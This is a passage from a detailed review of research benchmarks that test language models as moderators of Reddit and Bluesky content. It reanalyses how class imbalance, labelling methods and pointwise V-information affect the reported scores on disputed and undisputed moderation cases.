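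Unreliable answers of this kind also make differences between models look smaller. If the final action matched the majority only half the time, a model that always sided with the majority would score 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss. If it matched 70 per cent of the time, that model would score 70 per cent. A model that sided with the majority 90 per cent of the time would then score 66 per cent (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), provided its mistakes were unrelated to those in the log. The ten-point difference between the two models would shrink to four points.

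This objection matters little for disputes in which a moderator restored a comment that a crude filter had caught, because the whole team would probably have chosen the same final action. It matters most for disputes that involved only humans, and for disputes with a bot in which two people also contradicted each other.

Alipour and colleagues cite researchers who argue that disagreement often comes from the question itself rather than from someone's mistake, and they criticise the habit of assuming one authoritative label. Their benchmark still needs one label per case, and the log contains no better candidate than the recorded decision.

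A panel vote would be a better label than a single moderator's final decision, because it would not depend on who looked last. *Venire* describes a system that lets moderators send a case to a panel, where it stays in the queue until a set number of them have voted. Panel members vote without seeing each other's votes, and in the strictest version the majority decides. Researchers could also use the margin, such as five to nothing or three to two, to see how much the moderators agreed. However, moderation teams are already stretched and cannot vote on everything. Until a benchmark includes such votes, a wrong answer in a human-only dispute could mean that the model misunderstood the community, or only that it agreed with the moderator who acted first.

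## Tests of models given a community's rules

Most tests of language models as moderators measure how well a model does overall when given a community's written rules. They don't record whether a second moderator disagreed with the first, but their results are a baseline for judging how the model does on disputed cases.

### Early tests

For *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) sampled comments from 95 popular Reddit communities, taking from each 500 that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017 and 500 that had stayed up. They gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the community's description and rules and asked whether it would remove each comment. In the median community, GPT-3.5 matched the moderators' decisions 64 per cent of the time. Crossmod, an earlier tool trained on removals from the same dataset, had an accuracy of 86 per cent. The gap may overstate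 Crossmod's advantage, because removed comments were compared with comments that had stayed up rather than with approved ones, the problem Samory identified.

GPT-3.5 mostly erred by removing too few comments. Its median recall for removals was 40 per cent, with a precision of 83 per cent. A version released three months earlier had a recall of 63 per cent and a precision of 75 per cent on the same comments, so its strictness depended on the version as well as on the rules. Accuracy also varied by community, from 82 per cent in r/movies to 38 per cent in r/askscience. The r/askscience figure is doubtful, because the recall of 11 per cent and precision of 87 per cent that Kumar and colleagues report there would give an accuracy of about 55 per cent on a sample split evenly between removed and kept comments.

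Two raters then read the 244 comments in r/worldnews that the model had misjudged according to the moderation record. They sided with the model on 48 per cent of the comments it had removed but moderators had left up. One of these was a plain insult that broke the community's rule against personal attacks. The percentage is based on only about 80 comments from one community, and the raters were not its moderators.

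Kumar and colleagues also ran the model on new comments in late 2023, keeping the actual proportion that moderators removed, which averaged 2 per cent. Precision fell to 6 per cent, meaning that moderators had left up about 15 of every 16 comments the model flagged. In 4,131 of the mistakes, the comment was a reply, and the researchers asked the model again with the parent comment included. This corrected 40 per cent of the wrong removals but only 6 per cent of the missed removals, or 35 per cent overall. The overall figure is high because about 85 per cent of these mistakes were wrong removals. In the evenly split test, where 87 per cent of mistakes were missed removals, the same rates would have corrected only about 10 per cent. The researchers don't report how many correct answers the extra context would have made wrong.

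Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, tested how much the written rules help, using removals from the same period in 97 communities. ChatGPT's average F1 was 0.56 without the community's name, 0.70 with the name, and 0.68 with the name and the rules. A model they trained on each community's past removals reached 0.81. They suggest that most violations are insults, spam and the like, which ChatGPT recognises without being told, and that the more specific rules don't spell out what moderators look for. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, similarly argue that volunteers apply rules using knowledge of the community that a prompt lacks. But the rules did help in some communities, raising F1 from 0.57 to 0.70 in r/Games and from 0.32 to 0.48 in r/fantasyfootball.

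Kolla and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Mod*, found the same leniency in GPT-3.5 when judging posts. It passed 92 per cent of 600 compliant posts but caught only 43 per cent of 144 violating ones. The researchers assumed that popular posts were compliant, and they picked the violating posts by hand, wrote them themselves or generated them with ChatGPT, so neither set was based on moderators' logged decisions. The model did best where a violation had telltale wording, such as a "what if" question in r/AskHistorians. It missed a post in r/ChangeMyView whose author was only reporting a friend's view, although the subreddit requires people to hold the opinions they post.

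Software for detecting abusive language covers few of the rules that communities write. *Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need* (Cao, Domingo and colleagues, 2023) examined 41 rules from three communities. Simple pattern matching could enforce four of them, and only seven of the other 37 concerned toxic language. The researchers then tested GPT-4 and Llama-2 on the 23 rules of r/AskHistorians and showed the scores to 11 of its moderators. The moderators decided by majority vote that neither model was good enough to be useful for six rules, including those on sources, digressions and homework questions. Nearly every rule had only 11 to 13 examples, so one comment could change a rule's recall score by eight or nine percentage points. A moderator had chosen clear violations and left out borderline cases, so ambiguity probably does not explain the failures.

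### How PluRule works

In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test. It contains 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules from 1,989 Reddit communities, in nine languages. Each violating comment is paired with a compliant comment from the same discussion, and the model judges the two separately. The model receives the community's description and rules, then chooses from a shuffled list of all the rules and the option "no rules broken". For a violating comment, only the exact rule it broke counts as correct.

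Taking both comments from the same discussion prevents a model from scoring well with shortcuts such as treating every comment in a political quarrel as a violation, since half of the comments from that quarrel follow the rules.

The researchers had no moderation logs for these communities, so they relied on public replies in which a moderator told a user which rule a comment had broken. From an archive of about 15 billion comments, they extracted some 9 million written by moderators, leaving out accounts whose names suggested they were bots.

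To find the rule each moderator meant, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They compared every moderator's comment with every rule of its community and kept the comments that closely resembled one rule and were not close to any other. This left 672,493 comments.

Next, they found the comment that the moderator had replied to and looked in the same discussion for one that no moderator had answered. If there were several, they preferred the one that shared most of the preceding conversation, and then those deeper in the thread and with lower vote scores. Most attempts failed because some of the text or its author's account had been deleted, leaving 16,289 pairs. Finally, they used a language model to check each moderator's comment against the matched rule and discard cases where the moderator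 was only discussing the rule.

To check the labels, three of the authors read 100 of the moderators' comments and chose the rule that each one cited. All three agreed on 85, two of the three agreed on 12, and one author settled the last three. The automatic labels were correct for 96 of the 100, and all four errors were among the 12 on which the authors had split two to one. A sample of this size is consistent with a true accuracy of roughly 90 to 98 per cent. The check tested whether the software identified the rule the moderator cited, but not whether the moderator was right or whether the comments labelled compliant really were.

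### How the models scored

The strongest model that Kachwala and colleagues tested, OpenAI's then-flagship GPT-5.2, gave the correct answer 57.7 per cent of the time at best. Because half the comments are compliant, always answering "no rules broken" would be correct 50 per cent of the time. The researchers describe GPT-5.2 as only slightly better than this trivial baseline.

The comparison makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it is. Its accuracy averages its results on violating comments, for which it named the exact rule 43 per cent of the time, and compliant comments, of which it recognised 72 per cent. The baseline scores zero and 100 per cent because it never finds a violation, so it would be useless to a moderator even though its accuracy is only eight points lower. Communities in the dataset's source had 7.5 rules on average, so picking an option at random would be right only about 12 per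 cent of the time.

The researchers also calculated a score in which violations count twice as much as compliant comments. GPT-5.2's accuracy with all the context fell from 57.6 to 52.6 per cent, which they present as a worse result. But the baseline fell from 50 to 33.3 per cent, so GPT-5.2's lead grew from 7.6 to 19.3 points. The size of that lead therefore depends heavily on how much a missed violation matters compared with a false alarm.

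GPT-5.2 still performed poorly on both measures. It missed or misclassified more than half of the violations and wrongly flagged 28 per cent of the compliant comments.

The other models were three sizes of Qwen3-VL, whose weights anyone can download. They scored between 45 and 52 per cent when given all the context. Each size came in a version that answers directly and a version that reasons at length first, and the reasoning versions did worse overall. The largest reasoning version identified the exact rule for 40 per cent of violations, compared with 32 per cent for its direct counterpart, but it recognised only 59 per cent of compliant comments, compared with 73 per cent. Reasoning seems to have made it more inclined to find violations without making it better at distinguishing them from compliant comments. For GPT-5.2, using high rather than low reasoning effort made no significant difference.

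### What more context adds

To see how much models gain from the surrounding conversation, Kachwala and colleagues started with the comment alone, along with the community's description and rules, and added information step by step. These are the results for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort:

| Information given | Exact rule found in violating comments | Compliant comments recognised | Accuracy |
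|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 40.9% | 69.2% | 55.0% |
| + earlier comments in the thread | 42.8% | 69.7% | 56.2% |
| + the post that started the discussion | 42.2% | 72.4% | 57.3% |
| + labels showing who wrote what | 43.3% | 72.1% | 57.7% |
| + images | 42.6% | 72.7% | 57.6% |

All the steps together raise accuracy by less than three points. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to 1.3 points, so the contribution of any single step is uncertain.

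This looks very different from the result for GPT-3.5, where adding a parent comment corrected 35 per cent of mistakes. If context had corrected the same share of the mistakes GPT-5.2 made when it saw only the comment, and had caused no new ones, its accuracy would have risen from 55 to about 71 per cent. The two studies used different models, comments and methods. Kumar and colleagues retested only the comments that the model had got wrong, so its score could only go up, whereas Kachwala and colleagues retested every comment, so the added text could also turn correct answers into wrong ones.

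The ladder contains only what a visitor to the page could see, so the small gain also doesn't mean that context matters little to moderators. The ladder leaves out an author's earlier behaviour, which the researchers say is necessary for spotting repeat offenders and people evading bans. It also leaves out how the community's moderators decided similar cases, which Mazzoni and Failla (2026) have since tried adding in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*.

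### Which rules the models recognise

GPT-5.2's accuracy depended strongly on the kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Civility | 69% |
| Self-promotion | 63% |
| Giving evidence | 47% |
| Relevance | 44% |
| Low effort | 43% |

Each violation is paired with a compliant example, so a model that never reported a violation would score 50 per cent on every kind of rule. GPT-5.2 scored lower than that on rules about evidence, relevance and effort.

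Kachwala and colleagues note that rules on civility and self-promotion exist in far more communities than any others. They suggest that models learn such universal standards in training and struggle where local knowledge is needed. Their wider check gives this limited support. Across all 27 groups of rules, the prevalence of a kind of rule correlated only weakly with how well a model handled it, and the correlation was statistically significant for only one model.

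A somewhat different explanation is that an insult or an advertisement is usually visible in the comment itself, while whether a comment is relevant or shows enough effort depends on where a community draws the line. Two communities can draw it differently even when their rules have the same wording. This explanation would lead to much the same ranking, since insults and advertisements are also what most communities forbid.

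Models may also do well on civility because they choose it too readily. Kachwala and colleagues give an example from r/santamonica, a community about the Californian city. Members were discussing a lawsuit over the redevelopment of a hotel, and one argued that hotels bring customers and tax revenue. Another replied, "You must work for Dell", then accused Dell of avoiding taxes on the hotel and called him "a right wing a-hole".

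One of the community's seven rules is to respect other redditors, and another forbids calling people paid shills just because they disagree. The moderator had cited the second, but GPT-5.2 chose the first and focused on the insult as a personal attack. The first rule doesn't cover that insult, because it protects members of the community and the insult is aimed at Dell. GPT-5.2 did not mention the opening words in its reasoning, which is where the accusation against a member appears.

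In an approve-or-remove test, this answer would have counted as correct because GPT-5.2 found a violation. If it often defaults to civility rules, its score on those rules will be too high and its scores on other rules will be lower. One example can't show how common this is.

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) found a related weakness in a more controlled test. They asked GPT-5.2 and three other models to judge the same texts by separate criteria, including offensive wording and hostile intent. In one set of online comments, GPT-5.2 identified 94 per cent of those labelled as offensive in wording, but only 33 per cent of those labelled as hostile in intent. The models also tended to flag swearing that was mild, joking or quoted. The labels came from another model's ratings and fixed thresholds, so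 some of the apparent errors may be labelling mistakes. Even so, the results fit the Santa Monica case, in which the model focused on the comment's rudest words instead of its accusation.

Models do far better when they only have to judge general harms. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on posts from Bluesky, a site similar to Twitter. The models used Bluesky's short definitions to judge whether each post was rude, intolerant or threatening. They matched the decisions of Bluesky's official moderation service 84 to 98 per cent of the time. On rudeness, they agreed with human judges about as often as the judges agreed with one another.

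This test was easier than PluRule because the models applied one definition at a time, and the acceptable posts were a random sample of those the service had not labelled, rather than posts near the offending ones in the same argument. Other software also accounts for some of the models' success, because the researchers counted a "yes" whenever a cloud provider's safety filter blocked a post before the model could answer. In the test for threats, this happened with 255 posts for GPT-5 and 324 for GPT-4o.

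### How fair a test PluRule is

Naming the exact rule is harder than deciding whether to remove a comment, so PluRule's 57.7 per cent is not comparable with the 64 per cent that GPT-3.5 achieved in 2023 or with the scores in *The Gray Area*. Alipour and colleagues also extracted the rule a model cited when it answered "remove", but their macro-F1 depends only on the decision. Kachwala and colleagues don't publish how many of GPT-5.2's failures on violating comments were wrong rules and how many were answers of "no rules broken". If half were wrong rules, the model would have made the right approve-or-remove decision about 72 per cent of the time. The figure could in principle be anywhere from 58 per cent, if it never picked a wrong rule, to 86 per cent, if it flagged every violating comment.

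People might not do very well at naming the rule either. In the label check, the three authors could see the moderator's explanation, but all three agreed on the rule in only 85 of 100 cases. Someone who saw only the offending comment would have less information. A comment can also break two rules, and PluRule counts only the one the moderator mentioned as correct. The researchers did not have people take the test, so it is unclear how far below human performance 43 per cent is.

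A model that drafts explanations to users has to identify the exact rule a comment breaks, as does a tool like Rules Hub, which enforces only selected rules. A moderator who only wants doubtful comments flagged can tolerate the model naming the wrong rule.

Another difficulty is that PluRule uses the rules communities had in November 2025, while the moderators' replies all date from before March 2023. This gap is unlikely to have made many of the labels on violating comments wrong. A reply was included only if it closely matched a current rule, so if a community had since dropped the rule, the case would usually have been excluded.

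Rules added later are more of a problem, because they appear among the options. If a community banned political arguments in 2024, PluRule could count a political comment from 2021 as compliant, even though a model would be right to say that it breaks the rules in the prompt. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), which sorts communities' rules into seven broad regimes, gives some idea of how often rules change. The typical community changed regime about once or twice between its first archived record and July 2023. Wholesale changes therefore seem rare, but a community can add a rule without changing regime. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of later rules by using logs from Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, to recover the rules in force at the time of each removal. They used the data to train small models, so the paper gives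 no corresponding score for a prompted model.

Some of the comments labelled compliant may also be violations that nobody noticed. A moderator who replied to one comment in a discussion may not have read the rest. The preference for comments with low vote scores may increase the number of mislabelled comments, since users often vote down comments that break the rules. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that moderators often miss violations. When Crossmod flagged comments that had stayed up, moderators said they would have removed 95 per cent of them.

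Violations that moderators missed can explain only part of the result. In r/worldnews, the raters agreed with GPT-3.5 on 48 per cent of its apparent false alarms. If the same share of GPT-5.2's false alarms in PluRule were real violations, and it had named the right rule each time, its accuracy would rise from 58 to about 64 per cent. It would still have failed to identify the rule in 57 per cent of the violating comments, where a moderator had objected.

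PluRule also covers only violations that a moderator explained in public and whose text survived in the archive. Kachwala and colleagues expect this to favour milder offences, because moderators often remove serious ones without explanation. Milder violations are probably harder to recognise, so a model might do better on the full range of comments that moderators remove. Each public reply records a single moderator's decision, so some of the violations in PluRule may be comments that another moderator would have approved, and the dataset does not show which ones.

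## Disputed against undisputed cases: the direct test

Unlike the other benchmarks, *The Gray Area* records whether moderators contradicted one another. This let Alipour and colleagues score the same models on 500 disputed and 500 undisputed cases from each of 24 communities.

### Six models and eleven prompts

Anyone can download the weights of four of the six models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The number in each of their names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values set during training. The other two, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash, are cheaper versions of OpenAI's and Google's models, and the researchers paid to use them through the companies' programming interfaces.

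| Name in *The Gray Area* | Exact version | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | September 2024 |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | December 2024 |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen3-32B | April 2025 |
| GPT-5 Mini | gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 | August 2025 |

The researchers tried all eleven prompt templates on the four open models. Templates that asked for JSON, a format in which the model fills in named fields, produced a usable decision most often. They also gave three of the four models their highest macro-F1 scores.

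Prompt wording affected smaller models' scores more. The standard deviation of macro-F1 across the eleven templates was about 0.073 for Qwen 7B and 0.032 for Qwen 32B. To save money, the researchers ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash with a single JSON template, chosen based on the open models' results. Either model might have scored higher with a prompt tuned to it.

### The scores

These are the macro-F1 scores for each group:

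| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Dispute with a bot | Human-only dispute | Undisputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

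The 95 per cent intervals extend about 0.01 to 0.02 on either side of each score. They account for random variation in which cases the researchers sampled, but not for the choice of prompt, which could change a small model's score by several times that amount.

Even the best score, 0.61, is not far above guessing. If half the comments had been approved and half removed, a model equally accurate on both would score 0.61 by matching 61 decisions in 100, while a coin toss would match about 50. GPT-3.5 matched 64 per cent of decisions in the median community in 2023, but on an easier test, which used comments that moderators had not necessarily approved. When moderators in the two Reddit studies re-judged past comments, they matched the recorded outcome 72 to 74 per cent of the time, although the comments and the mix of outcomes were different.

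Size and recency made almost no difference on undisputed human cases. Llama 70B has nearly nine times as many parameters as Llama 8B but scored only 0.01 higher. GPT-5 Mini, the newest of the models with known release dates, scored slightly lower than both. Since such different models scored about the same, something other than ability may be limiting their scores, such as information missing from the prompt or decisions that another moderator would not have made.

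The table also shows that models score nearly as high on disputes with a bot as on undisputed human cases. They score as low on undisputed cases with a bot as on human-only disputes, and for every model the intervals for these two low-scoring groups overlap. This pattern does not fit the idea that disputes are what make cases hard for models, because both disputed groups should then score low and both undisputed groups high.

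Alipour and colleagues' conclusion that models do substantially worse on disputed cases holds for human-only disputes, but a bot takes part in at least 92 per cent of the disputes in the log. Bots also take 44 per cent of all actions, so undisputed cases with a bot are common. Weighting the average macro-F1 scores by those two percentages gives about 0.56 for disputed cases and about 0.53 for undisputed ones. This averaging is crude, but it gives no sign that models do worse on the typical disputed case than on the typical undisputed one.

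Alipour and colleagues attribute the pattern to the text, which they find harder to judge in the two low-scoring groups. In undisputed cases with a bot, the models may also have lacked information that the bot used. Some of the reasons in the log concern the user rather than the comment, such as a new account or low "karma", Reddit's tally of the votes a user has received. A bot can check an account's age, but the models saw only the comment and the community's description and rules. In a community that filters every comment by default, the final action may also be a removal that no person reviewed. A model that approved such a comment would count as wrong, even if every moderator on the team would have approved it.

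### How the outcomes fell within each group

The four groups are also hard to compare because macro-F1 depends on the mix of approvals and removals, which may differ between groups. Alipour and colleagues balanced the two outcomes within each half of the sample but not within each group, and they do not report how many cases in each group ended in removal.

The sequences in the log allow a rough estimate for disputes. Out of every 1,000 disputes, about 870 begin with a bot and end with a human. In 813 of these, the next action after the bot's removal is a human approval, and most of them presumably end there. The estimate assumes that the other 57 end in removal.

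Another 78 disputes begin and end with a human action. When a human acts first, that action is an approval 69 per cent of the time, so if each of these disputes has just two actions, about 54 end in removal and 24 in approval. Alipour and colleagues left out the remaining 52 or so of the 1,000 disputes, which end with a bot action.

Altogether, about 110 disputes end in removal and 837 in approval. To fill two equal quotas from such a log, the researchers had to pick removals at more than seven times the rate of approvals. About half of the removals come from human-only disputes, but hardly any of the approvals do. The lower two rows of this table show what happens when 500 of each outcome are drawn:

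| | End in removal | End in approval | Share ending in removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only disputes, per 1,000 in the log | 54 | 24 | 69% |
| Disputes with a bot, per 1,000 in the log | 57 | 813 | 7% |
| Human-only disputes, balanced sample of 1,000 | 242 | 15 | 94% |
| Disputes with a bot, balanced sample of 1,000 | 258 | 485 | 35% |

On this estimate, balancing the disputed half made the human-only group very unbalanced. The result depends little on how human-only disputes usually end. Even if those in the log had ended equally often in approval and removal, about 90 per cent of those in the sample would have ended in removal.

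The share of removals depends more on how the communities are weighted. The percentages come from pooling all 24 logs, so the busiest communities count most, whereas the sample gives every community equal weight. In a community where bots never took part in disputes, the human-only cases would be split exactly evenly. Three such communities among the 24 would lower the overall share of removals from 94 to about 78 per cent. The true share could therefore be well below 94 per cent, but an even split is unlikely.

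The undisputed half probably has the same imbalance. In the logs that Li and colleagues studied, 97 per cent of bots' approve-or-remove decisions were removals. A bot's removal is final if nobody contradicts it, so undisputed bot cases must be mostly removals. The undisputed human cases must then contain more approvals than removals for the half as a whole to have equal numbers of each.

The two groups that score low are therefore the two that probably consist mostly of removals.

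### What the mix does to macro-F1

The table below uses three invented models to show how much this could matter. The even-handed model matches moderators on 60 per cent of removals and 60 per cent of approvals, the lenient one on 40 per cent of removals and 80 per cent of approvals, and the strict one on 70 per cent of removals and 50 per cent of approvals. With equal numbers of removals and approvals, each would match 60 per cent of decisions overall. Each model's match rates for removals and approvals are the same in every group, so only the share of cases that ended in removal changes from column to column.

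| Invented model | 35% removals | 50% removals | 80% removals | 90% removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Lenient | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Strict | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The even-handed model's macro-F1 score falls from 0.60 to 0.48, although it is just as accurate on both approved and removed comments. In 100 evenly split cases, it approves 30 comments that moderators approved and 20 that they removed, so the precision of its approvals is 0.60. If moderators had removed 90 of the 100 comments, it would correctly approve 6 and wrongly approve 36. Its approvals would then have a precision of only 0.14 and an F1 score of 0.23. Macro-F1 gives that score the same weight as the much higher F1 score for removals, although moderators approved only ten comments.

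When 90 per cent of cases are removals, the invented models score from 0.39 to 0.52, the same range as the six real models on human-only disputes. On an even mix, the invented models' scores are almost the same, as the real models' are on undisputed human cases. A difference in leniency could therefore explain why the real models score similarly on undisputed cases but differ widely on disputed ones.

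Alipour and colleagues describe the leaning of only one model, Llama 70B. In disputed cases, it was somewhat more likely to match a moderator's removal than an approval. It also has one of the highest scores on human-only disputes, as one would expect if those disputes are mostly removals. Showing that this pattern holds in general would require the same information about the other five models.

Llama 8B's score of 0.39 on human-only disputes is a hint that the outcomes were not evenly split. If they had been, a model guessing at random would score that low only if it gave the same answer in more than nine cases out of ten, and a model with more varied answers would have to be wrong more often than right. Llama 8B is very unlikely to have given nearly every comment the same answer, since it scored 0.60 on undisputed human cases.

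A model can be wrong more often than right on disputed cases, because the first moderator may decide as the text suggests and the second may overrule that decision for a reason the text doesn't show. Alipour and colleagues call these cases "akin to adversarial examples by construction", meaning inputs designed to mislead a model. But reversals don't explain why Llama 8B scored 0.38 on the undisputed cases with a bot, since no decision was reversed in those. If a large majority of the cases were removals, that would account for both scores.

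Human-only disputes may still be harder for models than other cases. The real models scored 0.06 to 0.21 lower on them than on undisputed human cases. If 78 per cent of these disputes ended in removal, the even-handed model would score about 0.05 lower than with an even mix, and the lenient one about 0.10 lower. Part of the gap would then probably remain, and it could reflect ambiguous text, missing context or final actions that most of the team would not have taken. If 90 per cent ended in removal, the mix might account for the whole gap.

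The original data would make it easy to settle whether models do worse on human-only disputes. Recall for removals depends only on the removed comments, and recall for approvals only on the approved ones, so neither changes with the ratio of removals to approvals. Publishing both recall figures for each group would therefore allow a direct comparison. One score for each half of the data, disputed and undisputed, would also be a fair comparison because the researchers balanced both halves, but it would combine disputes between people with corrections of bots.

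Outsiders cannot do the calculation because Alipour and colleagues released their code but not their data, which includes hate speech, personal attacks and posts that expose people's private details.

### Whether better models would close the gap

In the abstract published in May 2026, Alipour and colleagues added a sentence that was not in the January version: "Focusing on improving these models is unpromising." The scores on undisputed human cases give this some support, because much larger or newer models did no better. But all six models date from a short period, and none was a flagship when the paper came out, so their scores are weak evidence about what later models can do.

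Much stronger models have appeared since. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested 14 of them, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on comments that groups of people had rated as toxic or not. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Unlike macro-F1, AUROC does not depend on how many comments are toxic. The 14 models scored between 0.84 and 0.905, where guessing would score 0.5.

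Yadav chose the comments to include many that divided the raters, but did not report separate scores for them. The sample of 56 comments was also too small to rank most of the models. Judging general toxicity is easier than applying a community's own rules, so these scores cannot be compared with the 0.61 in *The Gray Area*. Mazzoni and Failla ran newer systems on five moderation benchmarks in October 2026, but none of the benchmarks separates disputed from undisputed cases either.

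A test on Bluesky comes closer to a direct test because it includes decisions that human reviewers disagreed with. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), two researchers independently judged 4,000 posts by Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. The team then gave several models the policy and asked them to judge the same posts. The F1 scores here are for detecting unsafe posts, not an average over safe and unsafe posts.

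| Posts (1,000 of each) | Judged unsafe by the researchers | F1, GPT-5.6 | F1, Gemini 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Unlabelled, but similar to labelled posts | 34.6% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Labelled by Bluesky's moderation service | 83.7% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Scores were highest on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, but flagging every post in that set would give an F1 of 0.91. GPT-5.6 caught 98 per cent of the unsafe posts in the set, about 820, with a precision of 0.87. It therefore also wrongly flagged about 120 of the 163 acceptable posts, or roughly three-quarters. On random posts, it wrongly flagged fewer than 4 per cent of the acceptable ones, though its F1 was less than half as high.

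Those 163 posts resemble disputes with a bot that end in approval, because Bluesky had labelled them and human reviewers then disagreed. Six of Bluesky's nine main labels come from automated software. GPT-5.6 agreed with Bluesky on most of the posts, and Gemini 3.5 on about two-thirds. The models in *The Gray Area* did much better on disputes with a bot, perhaps because a keyword filter's mistakes, such as matching "entrenched", are easy to see. The mistakes of software that classifies images are probably more borderline. The comparison is loose, since the reviewers were researchers rather than Bluesky's moderators.

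Majumdar and colleagues also found that two researchers often disagreed about posts on which two of the models gave different answers. The researchers independently chose the better decision, or chose both or neither, and their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27. When one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, the researchers preferred the same decision only 40 per cent of the time.

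Studies that sort texts by whether human annotators agreed find that models do worse on the disputed ones. Nakamura and colleagues found that models agreed with people much less often on political texts that divided human coders. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found a similar drop with BERT, a much older and smaller language model, which they trained to recognise hateful and offensive posts. It was about 80 per cent accurate on posts where annotators had agreed and 58 per cent accurate where they had not.

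Muhumuza and colleagues then tried to make the training reflect the disagreement. A second version, which learned from the spread of the annotators' votes instead of the majority label, had the same drop of 22 percentage points. A third, which learned to predict each annotator's label separately, had a drop of 28 points. Three more attempts to repair the models failed to restore their accuracy on posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive.

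Part of such a drop is unavoidable, because even a perfect model cannot match everyone when people disagree. The same limit applies to human-only disputes in a moderation log, so models probably do worse on them than on cases a whole team would decide alike. But these studies used annotators rather than moderators, and none of them shows how much of the gap in *The Gray Area* would remain after correcting for the mix of outcomes.

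As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the test with newer models on cases that moderators disputed. Researchers without the original data would have to collect public logs again.

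## Whether the text itself is harder to judge

A prompted model fails to match the moderators either because it is weak or because the case is hard. To find out which, Alipour and colleagues used pointwise V-information (PVI) to estimate how much a comment's text reveals about the decision. They write that the results prove disputed cases are intrinsically difficult, so more capable models may not be enough.

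### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces V-information with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Claude Shannon's classical theory of information, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But someone with an ordinary computer learns almost nothing from them. V-information counts only the information that a reader with limited computing power can use. V is the set of prediction models available to that reader, such as all the models that training a particular neural network could produce.

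To calculate it, one finds the model in V that best predicts an outcome without any input, and the model that best predicts it from the text. The uncertainty of each is the average of −log2(p), where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that really occurred. V-information is the difference, in bits:

V-information = uncertainty without the text − uncertainty with the text

This is an average over a whole dataset. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned it into a score for a single example, which they called PVI. For a moderation case, the formula is:

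PVI = log2(probability of the recorded decision after reading the text) − log2(base rate of that decision)

The base rate is how often the decision occurs in the data. Alipour and colleagues sampled equal numbers of approvals and removals, so it is one half. Since log2(0.5) is −1, PVI is then log2(p) + 1:

| Probability given to the recorded decision | PVI in bits |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 |
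| 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.74 |
| 0.1 | −2.32 |
| 0.01 | −5.64 |

PVI has a maximum of 1 bit, because a choice between two equally common decisions involves only 1 bit of uncertainty, and it has no minimum. A PVI of zero means that reading the text did not help the model, and a negative PVI means that the text pointed the model towards the opposite decision.

### From comments to scores

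Alipour and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with about 355 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as Llama 8B. They split their 24,000 cases into five parts, fine-tuned the model on four, and had it predict the final actions in the fifth. They did this five times, leaving out a different part each time, so every case got its score from a model that had not trained on it. RoBERTa-large received only the text of the comment, while the prompted models also received the community's name, description and rules.

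Two of the published comments, both from human-only disputes that ended in removal, have PVIs of 0.906 and −2.887. Subtracting 1 from the PVI and raising 2 to the result gives the probability that RoBERTa-large assigned to removal, which was 0.94 for the first comment and 0.07 for the second. The first is a burst of abuse, including a slur, whose author asks to be banned. The second is a mild remark that "after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment".

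A low PVI means that the recorded decision was hard to predict, which has little to do with how long or complicated the writing is. Of two comments that are not hard to read, a post of several sentences about the price of court transcripts scored 0.856, while two short sentences from someone "buying in my downtime at work" scored −2.412.

Moderators can also contradict each other even when a text is clear, as they did over the abusive comment. At least one moderator approved it, perhaps as a considered judgement or perhaps while restoring a whole thread at once.

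### Harder and easier groups

The researchers sorted the cases in each of the four groups by PVI and compared cases at the same relative position. For example, they compared the PVI one-tenth of the way up the list of human-only disputes with the PVI at the same point in the list of undisputed human cases. This shows whether a group is harder throughout or just contains a few very hard cases.

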